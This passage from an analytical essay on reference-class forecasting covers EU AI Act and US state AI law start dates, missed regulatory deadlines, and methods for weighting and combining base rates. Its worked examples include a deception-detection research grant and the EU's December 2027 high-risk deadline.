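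Later evidence suggests that the record of standards requests is still useful. In July 2026 the European Commission drafted new deadlines for some of the standards that support another law, the Cyber Resilience Act. Its *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026) calls the change a "limited adjustment", so the delay may be small.

### Failure or sensible correction

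Critics can fairly call the delay a failure. If a hiring program wrongly rejects someone in early 2027, that person will not have the protection that the original Act promised. The effects will last well beyond December 2027. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, they cover it only if its maker significantly changes the design, and the amendment confirms that the maker may keep selling new copies of the same model. A company that launches a loan-scoring program in November 2027 may therefore never have to make it comply. Under the original timetable, only systems launched before August 2026 would have had this exemption. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

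Some people who wanted looser rules were unhappy too. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" instead of fixing the problem. If Raposo is right, companies will face the same problem in 2027.

The delay was arguably a sensible correction, because starting on time would have achieved less than it seems. Companies would have had to guess what the requirements meant, and some countries had no authority ready to tell them or to check their work. According to the amendment's preamble, this would have raised costs by more than the original date was worth. Starting on time would also have favoured firms with large legal departments. Banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*),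 though they had an obvious interest in it.

By mid-2026 the delay was probably the better choice, at least for rules that needed standards. The avoidable mistake was the original schedule. The EU published the final Act in July 2024, less than 25 months before the rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply, but an average harmonised standard took 37 months to draft. Starting the standards work in 2023 helped, but the drafters had to adapt to a law whose text was still changing. Legislators could have allowed three and a half years at the outset, which would have given companies roughly the date they now have without the uncertainty.

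The Commission proposed a delay only eight and a half months before the deadline, and Parliament and the Council used almost all of that time. If they had needed another week, the high-risk rules would have applied until the delay took effect. Companies could not safely stop preparing until the delay was settled. The EU had settled the delay to the medical devices regulation about a month before its deadline, and the delay to MiFID II about six months before. A forecaster following such a law should therefore expect the official date to remain in place until very late, even when the people preparing for it no longer believe in it.

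## US state AI laws: which start dates held

Colorado's AI Act was the first broad AI law in any US state. It covered many of the same decisions as the EU's high-risk rules, such as who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and its start date also slipped. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect as planned in January 2026. New York and Illinois have similar laws due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

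| | Colorado | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act (SB 24-205), replaced by SB 26-189 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| Signed | 17 May 2024, replacement 14 May 2026 | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Original start | 1 February 2026 | 1 January 2026 | March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Current start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
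| Needed from others | Attorney general's rules (replacement only) | A state channel for reporting incidents | A state office and a register of developers | Independent auditors |
| Companies covered | Probably thousands | Probably a dozen or fewer | Probably a dozen or fewer | Probably a dozen or fewer |
| Starts later | State enforcement reports, 2028 | Some state reports and reviews, 2027 | Yearly reports by the state office | Annual audits, 2028 |

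The company numbers are rough estimates. California's main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have over $500 million in annual revenue. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, and some of those are probably too small to qualify. As Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* (2026), Colorado's new law has no minimum size and applies to nonprofits, so it could reach any employer, landlord or clinic that uses software to help make such decisions.

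### Colorado's two postponements

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had reservations about the Act when he signed it and asked legislators to revisit it in 2025, before it took effect, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). They could not agree on changes in the regular session, and in a special session that August they agreed only to delay the start date. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* moved it from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

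In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act on grounds that included free speech and equal protection (PPC Land, *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*). The federal government joined the case on xAI's side. Legislators then introduced a replacement bill on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, according to the official record, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the old law was due to start.

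The start date slipped 11 months from the original, which is 54% of the planned wait of 20½ months. But the law due to start in January is much narrower than the one that slipped. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care among the provisions legislators removed. Companies will mainly have to tell people that they use such software, explain its part in any refusal and offer a human review. Someone who asked in 2024 when Colorado would require developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination should therefore record that the requirement never took effect, rather than an 11-month delay.

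Sources disagree about this in ways that could change the outcome of a bet. AI Law Tracker, a website that lists state laws, gives the 2024 Act a start date of 1 January 2027, as if legislators had only postponed it, while Zweifel-Keegan calls it "never implemented". The legislature's page lists the new law's effective date as 14 May 2026, because it became law when Polis signed it, but the duties on companies start in January 2027.

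The attorney general had not written rules under the 2024 Act because people expected a new law. The Act allowed him to write rules but did not require any. In April 2026, StateScoop reported that he did not intend to write them until the legislative session ended, since legislators might change the law. So, unlike in the EU, missing rules do not seem to have caused the delay.

The replacement law requires rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says the office filed a draft on 11 August and promised a revised one by 23 September. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) gives the revised draft's date as 6 October. The rules were still in draft at the public hearing on 26 October.

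According to the legislature's summary, the law's duties start on 1 January, and the attorney general must separately adopt rules by the same day. Late rules would therefore leave companies with duties but less guidance. Davis Polk wrote in August that the law would take effect in January "provided" the attorney general had finished the rules, but the summary contains no such condition. Businesses had asked for more time to comply, but the revised draft kept the January date. The Chamber responded by asking for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Barring a last-minute change, the duties will very likely start on time.

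### California, New York and Illinois

There was much less time to delay SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and it took effect three months later. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for these documents, so companies did not have to wait for standards to be written.

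Companies had also already done most of the work needed to comply. The twelve companies in METR's count had published their safety policies voluntarily or under earlier international commitments. Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days early. This is good evidence that companies could meet the date, but weak evidence that a similar law requiring something new would start smoothly.

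A few parts of SB 53 come later, including a report on a proposed public computing cluster, due by 1 January 2027, and a yearly review of the law's definitions (ZwillGen, 2025). These are tasks for the state, so a delay would not affect what developers have to do.

New York's law looks on time only when measured against its amended start date. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after signing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after they agreed to amend it, and the agreed amendments moved the start from March 2026 to 1 January 2027, more than nine months later than under the text she signed. The amended law has a state office to oversee developers, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that registration has opened. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline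 than California's.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Legislators gave the audits an extra year, which made it much easier to start the rest of the law on time.

### When enforcement can begin

A law can start on its planned date without being enforceable, as will almost certainly happen in Colorado. On 27 April 2026, a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the attorney general (Chung 2026, *Minute Order*). The attorney general may not investigate or pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. The order's wording also covers the replacement law and is not limited to violations by xAI.

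The company does not have to make that request until 28 days after the final rules. An invented adoption date shows how long this could take:

1. The attorney general adopts the rules on 15 December 2026, so xAI has until 12 January 2027 to file.
2. The court takes 37 days to rule, as a federal court did in a similar xAI case in Minnesota, and refuses to block the law on 18 February.
3. The protection covers violations up to 4 March.
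4. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. For a violation on 5 March, that period ends in early May at the earliest.

Enforcement would therefore begin about four months after the law, even if Colorado won and the court moved quickly. If xAI won, it could take far longer. *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, by the legislature's analysts (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026), describes the order as postponing enforcement until the court rules. But the order also bars enforcement after the ruling for violations committed before the cut-off.

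Colorado has also budgeted very little for enforcement. Armstrong and Vivek estimate that the law will cost the Department of Law about $56,000 in the first year, for writing the rules, and nothing in the second. They expect the department's existing staff to handle complaints. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw complains that this gives companies nothing definite to plan around. The first annual report on enforcement is due in January 2028, so forecasters may have to wait a year for good evidence of whether the law has any effect.

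Lawsuits do not always delay enforcement. In March 2026 a federal court refused xAI's request to block a California law that makes developers disclose what data they trained their models on. xAI also challenged Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of real people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the ban took effect on 1 August 2026 and that the court refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. Both states opposed xAI's requests, whereas Colorado agreed to hold off on enforcement.

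California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, according to O'Melveny. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but much harder to check whether the company follows it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disagreed and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Developers must also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state's emergency office, every three months by default, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Because the summaries go to that office, they are of little use to outsiders trying to measure compliance.

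### Missed deadlines for federal rules

The federal government has a much longer record of deadlines for writing rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which rewrote financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, required nearly 400 rules and set deadlines for about 280 of them. By July 2012, 221 deadlines had passed, and agencies had missed a little over 60% of them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The firm counted a deadline as met if the agency had since finished the rule, even late, so the share that missed the actual date was higher.

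The record for environmental rules was even worse. In 1985 the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute reviewed more than 300 deadlines in environmental laws and found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only 14% of those Congress set for it. Congress had often chosen short deadlines to put pressure on an agency it distrusted, so the 14% figure probably overstates the risk for an agency that helped choose its own date.

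*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, 2008) compared federal rules with and without statutory deadlines and found that deadlines had only a modest effect on speed. It also found that agencies with a deadline were more likely to skip the usual public comments, much as the EU's standards bodies dropped a vote to save time.

States miss these deadlines too. A privacy law that California voters approved in 2020 required regulations by July 2022. The regulations on automated decisions received final approval in September 2025, more than three years late, and companies must comply from January 2027.

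This record gives a base rate for late rules but not for late laws, because a late rule delays a law only if legislators wrote the law that way. Dodd-Frank's derivatives provisions could not start until at least 60 days after any rule they required, so a late rule delayed them too. Its ban on banks trading for their own profit, known as the Volcker rule, had a fixed start date. The ban took effect in July 2012 as planned, but regulators did not finish the implementing rule until December 2013, and the Federal Reserve gave banks until July 2015 to comply. A forecast of the start date alone would have been correct but would have missed the three-year wait before the ban had much effect on banks.

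Like the Volcker rule, Colorado's new law has duties that start on a fixed date. A forecaster who knew nothing else could reasonably give the rules a 60% chance of being late. That would have been a sensible starting point in May, but it is probably too pessimistic for an office that had revised its draft and reached its hearing by late October.

### Do laws that require only documents start on time?

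The comparison between Colorado and California suggests that short laws requiring companies to publish documents start on time, while laws that depend on further rules are delayed. This makes sense because a company can write a document without waiting for a regulator. California's law on training data fits the pattern, since it requires a published summary and started as planned in January 2026.

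Other laws count against the rule. California's SB 942, which requires large AI providers to mark AI-generated content and offer a free detection tool, did not depend on agency regulations, but legislators still moved its start from January to August 2026. Illinois's HB 3773, which covers AI in hiring and other employment decisions, told the state's human rights department to write regulations on notifying workers. The law started on 1 January 2026 even though the department had not finished them. New York's RAISE Act is mostly about documents, but its start moved by nine months if we count from the signed text. Colorado, the case that suggested the rule, is also a poor example of it, because the Act that slipped did not require any regulations.

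A better guide may be whether politicians had settled their disagreements before the governor signed. Newsom vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts. SB 53 adopted key elements of their report. Hochul negotiated her changes before signing. Polis signed first and asked for changes later, which gave opponents 20 months to get them. This explanation was also fitted to the cases after the fact, so it needs testing on other laws. One advantage is that a forecaster can check it on the day of signing.

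Four laws are weak evidence for either explanation, and only one of them, SB 53, has started so far. Suppose the New York and Illinois laws start in January, so that all three laws on frontier models count as punctual. If exactly one of the four laws was going to slip for unrelated reasons, there was still a 25% chance that it would be Colorado's. Three punctual starts out of three are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 100%. The laws are also not independent, since New York and Illinois could borrow from California, and companies can reuse much of the same paperwork.

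The audits in Illinois will be a better test because developers cannot meet that requirement alone. They need independent auditors who understand frontier models and can agree on what an audit should cover. Legislators also have all of 2027 to change the date. A forecaster should therefore be much less confident that the audits will start on time in 2028 than that the rest of the law will start in January.

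## Comparing the cases and combining several classes

In seven of the nine cases, a forecaster could have used several reference classes. The classes usually gave different forecasts, and the errors went in both directions.

| Case | Forecast from each class | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh trams | Light rail: up to 25% over the base estimate. Rail: 40% at P50, 57% at P80. Roads: 44%. Non-standard works: 66% | 52% over budget | Light rail and roads too low, non-standard works too high |
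| AI data centres | Solar farms: on time. Wind farms: 22% late. Fossil-fuel plants: 36% late. Nuclear plants: 65% late | 7–30% late at the three sites that passed 1 GW | Solar too early, nuclear too late |
| Driverless cars | Consumer software: 100 cities by 2024. Car features: most of the fleet in the 2040s. Aviation: a human on board until the 2060s | 15 cities in October 2026 | Software too early, aviation too late |
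| Generative AI at work | Smartphones: 35% of adults in 2026. Personal computers: 44% of workers in 2034. Electrification: 5% of work hours in 2038 | 60.8% of adults under 65, 40.5% of workers and 5.3% of hours in August 2026 | All too late |
| Human-level AI | Ambitious technologies: 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Famous conjectures: 9% chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027. Earlier benchmarks: FrontierMath mostly solved in about two years | AGI still open, a Millennium problem solved in 2026, FrontierMath at 94% | Conjectures too late, benchmarks about right |
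| Company goals | No class with more than a few members | One goal met, one abandoned, one open | No forecast to score |
| Funded safety projects | Small grants: 48–74% succeed. Basic research: 71%. New drugs: 8% | No separate record for safety research | Unknown |
| EU AI Act | GDPR: August 2026. Three delayed laws: August 2027. Standards requests: October 2027 | Now due in December 2027 | All too early |
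| US state laws | Federal rule deadlines: over 60% missed | One law started on time, two moved, one is due in January | The class covers rules, not start dates |

The tram figure comes from Flyvbjerg and Budzier. According to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*, the public inquiry later estimated the total cost at £835.7 million, which would make the overrun somewhat larger.

### Features that go with the errors

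Projects that repeated something their builders had already done stayed fairly close to schedule. Abilene's later buildings and Waymo's new cities are the best examples. It is much harder to predict when the first unit will be finished, because nobody yet knows which problems will come up.

Projects that had to wait for somebody else often ran late. Meta had finished tents at Prometheus but had no power for them, and the EU had rules for high-risk AI but hardly any standards. Colorado's AI Act is an exception, since it slipped even though it required no further regulations.

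Commercial demand seems to speed up a product mainly once somebody knows how to make it work. Demand helped OpenAI's research intern and the spread of chatbots, but Ford and Lyft both missed their dates for driverless cars, even though they also had a great deal to gain from them.

Vague goals let people disagree about whether a project succeeded, even when they don't make it late. A forecaster therefore has to define success before any base rate is useful.

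All these explanations came after the results were known, and nine cases are too few to test them. Suppose a forecaster describes five cases with yes-or-no features, and a coin toss decides each answer. Any one feature has a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly separating the late cases from the punctual ones, and if the forecaster tries ten features, there is a 48% chance that at least one will do so. The features above are useful for suggesting questions about a new project, but they can't support a numerical adjustment.

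### Close matches and large classes

A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but has fewer members, so its base rate is less certain. If one of three past projects failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 1% to 91%. If 15 of 46 failed, nearly the same share, the range is 20% to 48%. Edinburgh's planners could choose between a class of three road schemes and a class of 46 rail projects, but in their case the larger class was also the closer match.

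Franklin (2010) points out in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* that the uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, which Oxford Global Projects wrote for the British government in 2020, sets a minimum of 20 projects per class. Britain had only 18 suitable rail projects, so the firm recommended using 355 from around the world. By that standard, the classes of five data centres, six EU laws and four state laws are all too small.

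Even 46 projects may be too few to estimate a P50 reliably. The older class of 46 rail projects had a P50 uplift of 40%, but the newer class of 355 has a P50 of 19%. The P80 rose only from 57% to 60%. With the newer P50, the Edinburgh line's base estimate of £449 million becomes £534 million, just under its £545 million of funding. The larger class therefore reverses the conclusion that the project was more likely than not to exceed its funding, though the risk is still substantial.

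A large class can also hide important differences. Among 1,318 IT projects worldwide, the P50 for delay was zero and the P80 was 58%. Among 36 British projects, they were 51% and 140%. A forecaster with a 36-month plan would get a P50 of 36 months from the first class and 54 months from the second. But the British projects had an average cost overrun of 9%, compared with 42% for the rest, so the worldwide class may be too optimistic about a British project's schedule and too pessimistic about its cost.

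### Choosing a class by statistics

*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) argues that choosing a reference class is the same task as choosing a statistical model. Someone predicting students' grades from their hours of study could draw a straight line through the data or a wavy curve that touches every point. The line may miss a real pattern, while the curve treats chance variation as a pattern and so predicts new students' grades badly. Cheng thinks broad classes have the same problem as the line and narrow classes the same problem as the curve.

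Statisticians have formulas for balancing fit against complexity. One of the best known, the Akaike information criterion, can be applied to the six earlier EU laws, of which three kept their start dates:

score = 2 × (number of rates estimated) − 2 × ln(probability of the observed results)

| Division of the six laws | Rates estimated | Probability of the results | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 1 | 1/64 | 10.3 |
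| Laws that needed standards, data systems or certifiers, and laws that did not | 2 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Six classes of one law each | 6 | 1 | 12.0 |

Lower scores are better. Six separate classes fit the past perfectly, as the wavy curve does, but get the worst score because they require six rates. The formula is meant for much larger samples, so the table only illustrates the method.

Cheng acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the single best model. A court doesn't need to, because each side proposes a class and the jury only has to decide which is better. A forecaster working alone has no opponent to propose a class they overlooked.

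Franklin prefers a simpler approach, in which the forecaster finds the features correlated with the outcome and then uses the cases that share all of them with the new case. A correlated feature can add nothing to a forecast that already uses other features. In the 2020 transport data, projects with longer planned durations overran by more, but the trend was no longer significant once the analysts allowed for project type.

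If too few cases share all the relevant features, the forecaster must use wider classes, whose rates may conflict. Franklin gives an invented example in which 99% of Texans but only 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and asks how likely a Texan philosopher is to be one. He calls the problem of combining the two rates "unsolved" and warns that any combination of such different figures is unreliable.

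Someone who makes many predictions is better able to check conflicting models against results. If two models disagree about a large group of cases, Roth and Tolbert propose treating that group as a reference class of its own. Suppose one model gives each of 100 grants a 70% chance of success and another gives each a 30% chance. Once the results are in, the success rate will be far from at least one model's prediction, and the funder can correct that model.

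### Using several classes

Kahneman advised looking at more than one class and thinking harder if they disagree. The forecaster David Manheim recommends something similar in *Multitudinous outside views*, where he argues that every reference class depends on a model of how the world works. His example is Tesla's share price in 2020. Over the previous year the price had been between $200 and $1,000 about 90% of the time, but by then it was already $1,800, so that record was nearly useless. He would have used option prices, which reflect what traders expect.

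When readers asked Manheim how to weight the classes, he replied that weights were better than nothing, but that understanding what causes the outcome mattered more. A forecaster can follow both suggestions by treating each class as a theory about the new case, and its weight as the probability that the theory is right. For example, a forecaster who thinks a project has a 70% chance of behaving like a software project and a 30% chance of behaving like basic research would give those classes weights of 70% and 30%.

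On this reading, the arithmetic mean is the correct way to combine the rates. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the right formula depends on what the numbers mean. They give the example of combining 30% and 80%:

| What the two numbers mean | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of success under two equally likely theories, one of which is true | Average | 55% |
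| Two forecasts based on independent evidence, both starting from 50% | Multiply the odds | 63% |
| The chances that two independent attempts will succeed, when one success is enough | 1 − 0.7 × 0.2, which is 1 − 0.14 | 86% |

The third formula suits a funder who supports several different projects and needs only one to work, like the governments that paid for Covid-19 vaccines. The second formula is usually wrong for reference classes, which often share cases and so aren't independent evidence.

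Many forecasters instead use the geometric mean of the odds. For chances of 1% and 10%, it gives about 3.2%, compared with 5.5% for the ordinary average. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average when the forecaster doesn't know which of two experts to trust. The arithmetic supports this, because if 100 projects each have a 1% chance and another 100 each have a 10% chance, about 11 of the 200 will succeed, which is 5.5%. Methods based on log odds have done well at combining many people's forecasts in tournaments, but each of those people knew something about the same question.

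The choice of mean matters little for rates of 40% and 60%, but a lot for rare events. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the risk that AI much more capable than humans would cause human extinction. One class was based on how often species died out after a far more intelligent species appeared, with examples such as the large animals that vanished soon after humans arrived. The estimates ranged from 0% to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 6.69%, and their weighted geometric mean was 0.524%, about 13 times lower.

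A geometric mean multiplies the estimates together, so one very small figure pulls it down sharply, and a single zero makes it zero. Freitas-Groff avoided this by replacing zeros with the next-lowest estimate, but the result then depends on how small that estimate is. Some of the other averages in the document are also wrong. For example, it gives an arithmetic mean of 30.5% for estimates between 34.3% and 69.3%, but a properly weighted average can't be lower than the lowest estimate. The species example still shows how much the formula matters, but both figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

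### Forecasting a three-year safety project

The example is again the team of four with a three-year grant to build a tool that detects deception in AI models. Here, the team already has a prototype that worked on one small model. An outsider must be able to check whether the project succeeded, so success means that within 36 months an independent evaluator finds that the tool catches at least 90% of planted deceptions in models the team has never seen and wrongly flags no more than 5% of honest answers.

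| Class | Success rate | Weight (judgement) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs entering Phase II that win approval | 15% | 60% | 9.0 points |
| IT projects that finish on schedule | about 50% | 20% | 10.0 points |
| European Research Council projects that lead to a breakthrough | 21% | 20% | 4.2 points |
| **Forecast** | | **100%** | **23%** |

The weights are judgements. Drugs get the most weight because the biggest doubt is whether the idea will work outside the conditions in which the team developed it. The 20% for IT projects is the chance that the method already works and the team only has to finish on time. The remaining 20% allows for the project being more like ordinary ambitious research.

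Sempere's small grants are left out of the comparison because their test of success was much easier. The IT figure is probably too high, since it covers only completed projects. The drug figure already counts programmes that companies dropped for lack of money, so there is no separate deduction for them.

A sensitivity check changes one choice at a time:

| Change | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
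| Equal weights | 29% |
| 80% on drugs and 10% on each of the others | 19% |
| 60% on IT projects and 20% on each of the others | 37% |
| British IT projects only, of which about 20% finish on schedule | 17% |
| No working prototype, so the drug rate is 8% | 19% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 21% |

A reasonable forecast is therefore about one in four, and anything above 40% would be hard to justify from these records. The averaging rule makes little difference here. The weight on IT projects matters most, so a funder with a day for research should use it to find out whether the method works on a second model.

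The funder's own estimate could also change the forecast. If staff as well calibrated as Open Philanthropy's had studied the project and given it a 70% chance, the forecast should be well above 23%. An estimate from the applicants deserves less weight, because they are competing for the money.

### Forecasting the EU's December 2027 date

The second question is whether the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027. These rules cover eight areas (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For this forecast, the date counts as met only if the rules start on time in all eight areas for newly marketed systems.

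The December 2027 date belongs to two natural reference classes, both very small. The first is revised dates. The EU postponed its rules on financial trading, medical devices and radio equipment once each, and all three then started on the revised date. The second is fixed dates that legislators chose before most of the standards existed. The original dates for the same three sets of rules were of this kind, and all three were missed.

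Three successes out of three do not justify a rate of 100%. Freitas-Groff uses a common correction for rare events, which adds half a success and half a failure to the record:

estimated rate = (successes + ½) ÷ (cases + 1)

This gives 87.5% (3.5 ÷ 4) for revised dates and 12.5% (0.5 ÷ 4) for original ones. Weighting revised dates at 70% and original dates at 30%, which is again a judgement, gives a 65% chance that the date holds (0.7 × 87.5% + 0.3 × 12.5%).

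| Change | Chance that the date holds |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| 90% weight on revised dates | 80% |
| Equal weights | 50% |
| Colorado's missed June 2026 date added to the revised dates | 53% |
| Later extensions for older medical devices counted as a missed revised date | 48% |
| Both of the last two changes | 39% |

This forecast is much less stable than the first. Adding one case moves it by 12 points, and there are good arguments for and against including Colorado, whose legislators work very differently from the EU's.

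A calculation based on the causes of delay provides a check. If the standards take the average time to produce, they will be ready in October 2027, only two months before the deadline, and standards on some subjects will probably take longer. A forecaster might put the chance of important standards being late at 60%, and the chance of another postponement in that case at 50%. That gives a 30% chance of delay and a 70% chance that the date holds. The two methods give roughly similar results, though both rely partly on the same three laws.

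The EU started other parts of the Act on time in August 2026, but if Raposo is right about the amendment, companies will have reason to ask for more time again.

The forecast should also change as the deadline approaches. Suppose that half of all delays would be formally proposed by April 2027. If there is no proposal by then, the chance that the date holds rises from 65% to 0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5), or 79%. It should not rise much further just because there is still no proposal, since the EU has settled earlier delays very late.

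### The objection that AI risk has no valid class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class because it is unlike anything that has happened. They dismiss comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, because none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also think a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast owes the public an explanation of how the forecast was made.

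Freitas-Groff's results give them some support. The estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes are used and how they are combined. Freitas-Groff replies that a wide range can still be informative, because it shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. The high numbers here depend heavily on what humans have done to other species. Knowing this is useful in an argument but gives a government very little help in choosing a policy.

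The objection is much weaker for the two forecasts above. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind". Their range runs from coin tosses through car accidents and political events to extinction from AI. Grants and start dates belong in the middle, since thousands of projects have finished and many laws have taken effect.

Forecasts in the middle of the range can also be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never forecasts below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. By contrast, about 80 finished projects would usually be enough to tell a true success rate of 23% from one of 37%. A large funder could collect that many in a few years.

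### The objection that AI makes past research rates obsolete

Another objection is that researchers now have AI tools that the people in the historical records lacked. The Millennium problems are the strongest evidence for this, because a rate based on human mathematicians became misleading once AI could solve such problems.

The size of the correction depends on how much of the project AI speeds up. Suppose AI does 60% of the work on a 36-month project five times as fast and leaves the other 40% unchanged. The project then takes 36 × (0.6 ÷ 5 + 0.4), or about 19 months. Even if AI did its share instantly, the rest would take more than 14 months. That remaining work could easily consist of meetings, getting access to new models and independent testing.

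Finishing early gives the team time to try another idea, though it doesn't make the first one more likely to work. If the team can make two attempts in three years and each has an independent 23% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.77², or 41%. Two attempts by the same team will probably share some weaknesses, so the real figure should be between 23% and 41%. This correction is large, but it still starts from the 23% success rate in the old record.

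The correction should be smaller for the EU's date. AI can help experts write a draft standard, but the public consultation still takes time, and legislators decide whether to postpone a law for reasons that have little to do with writing speed.

The best reference class would be projects whose teams all used current tools. Few such projects have finished, and those that have are probably the most successful, since slow and troubled ones are still running. Until more finish, a forecaster can use the older record and state the correction separately, so others can see how much of the forecast depends on it.

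### Guarding against a convenient choice

Anyone with several classes to choose from can pick the one that gives the answer they want. Cheng warns that lawyers will propose plausible classes that help their side, rather than absurd ones that a jury would reject.

Statistical formulas offer little protection against this. *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection* identifies two practices that such formulas cannot correct: designing a model after looking at the data and including candidates without a good reason. The division of the EU laws into two classes came after the results were known, so its excellent score is weak evidence for it.

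The most effective safeguard is to write down the question, the definition of success, the classes and their weights before looking up any rates. This is easy for a funder who assesses many grants and can use the same classes for all of them. It is harder for most forecasters, who already know the field. They can at least publish the forecast from every class they considered and explain why they rejected any of them. If Edinburgh's planners had done this, their funders would have seen uplifts of 57% and 66% as well as the 44% for roads.

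A second person can act as Cheng's opposing lawyer and propose the class least favourable to the first person's conclusion. The two should then agree on a test for any later adjustment. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* asks for objective evidence before anyone lowers an uplift, and the same test should apply to adjustments in the other direction. A critic who wants to lower a safety team's chances because its field is "different" also needs evidence that the difference has affected past results.
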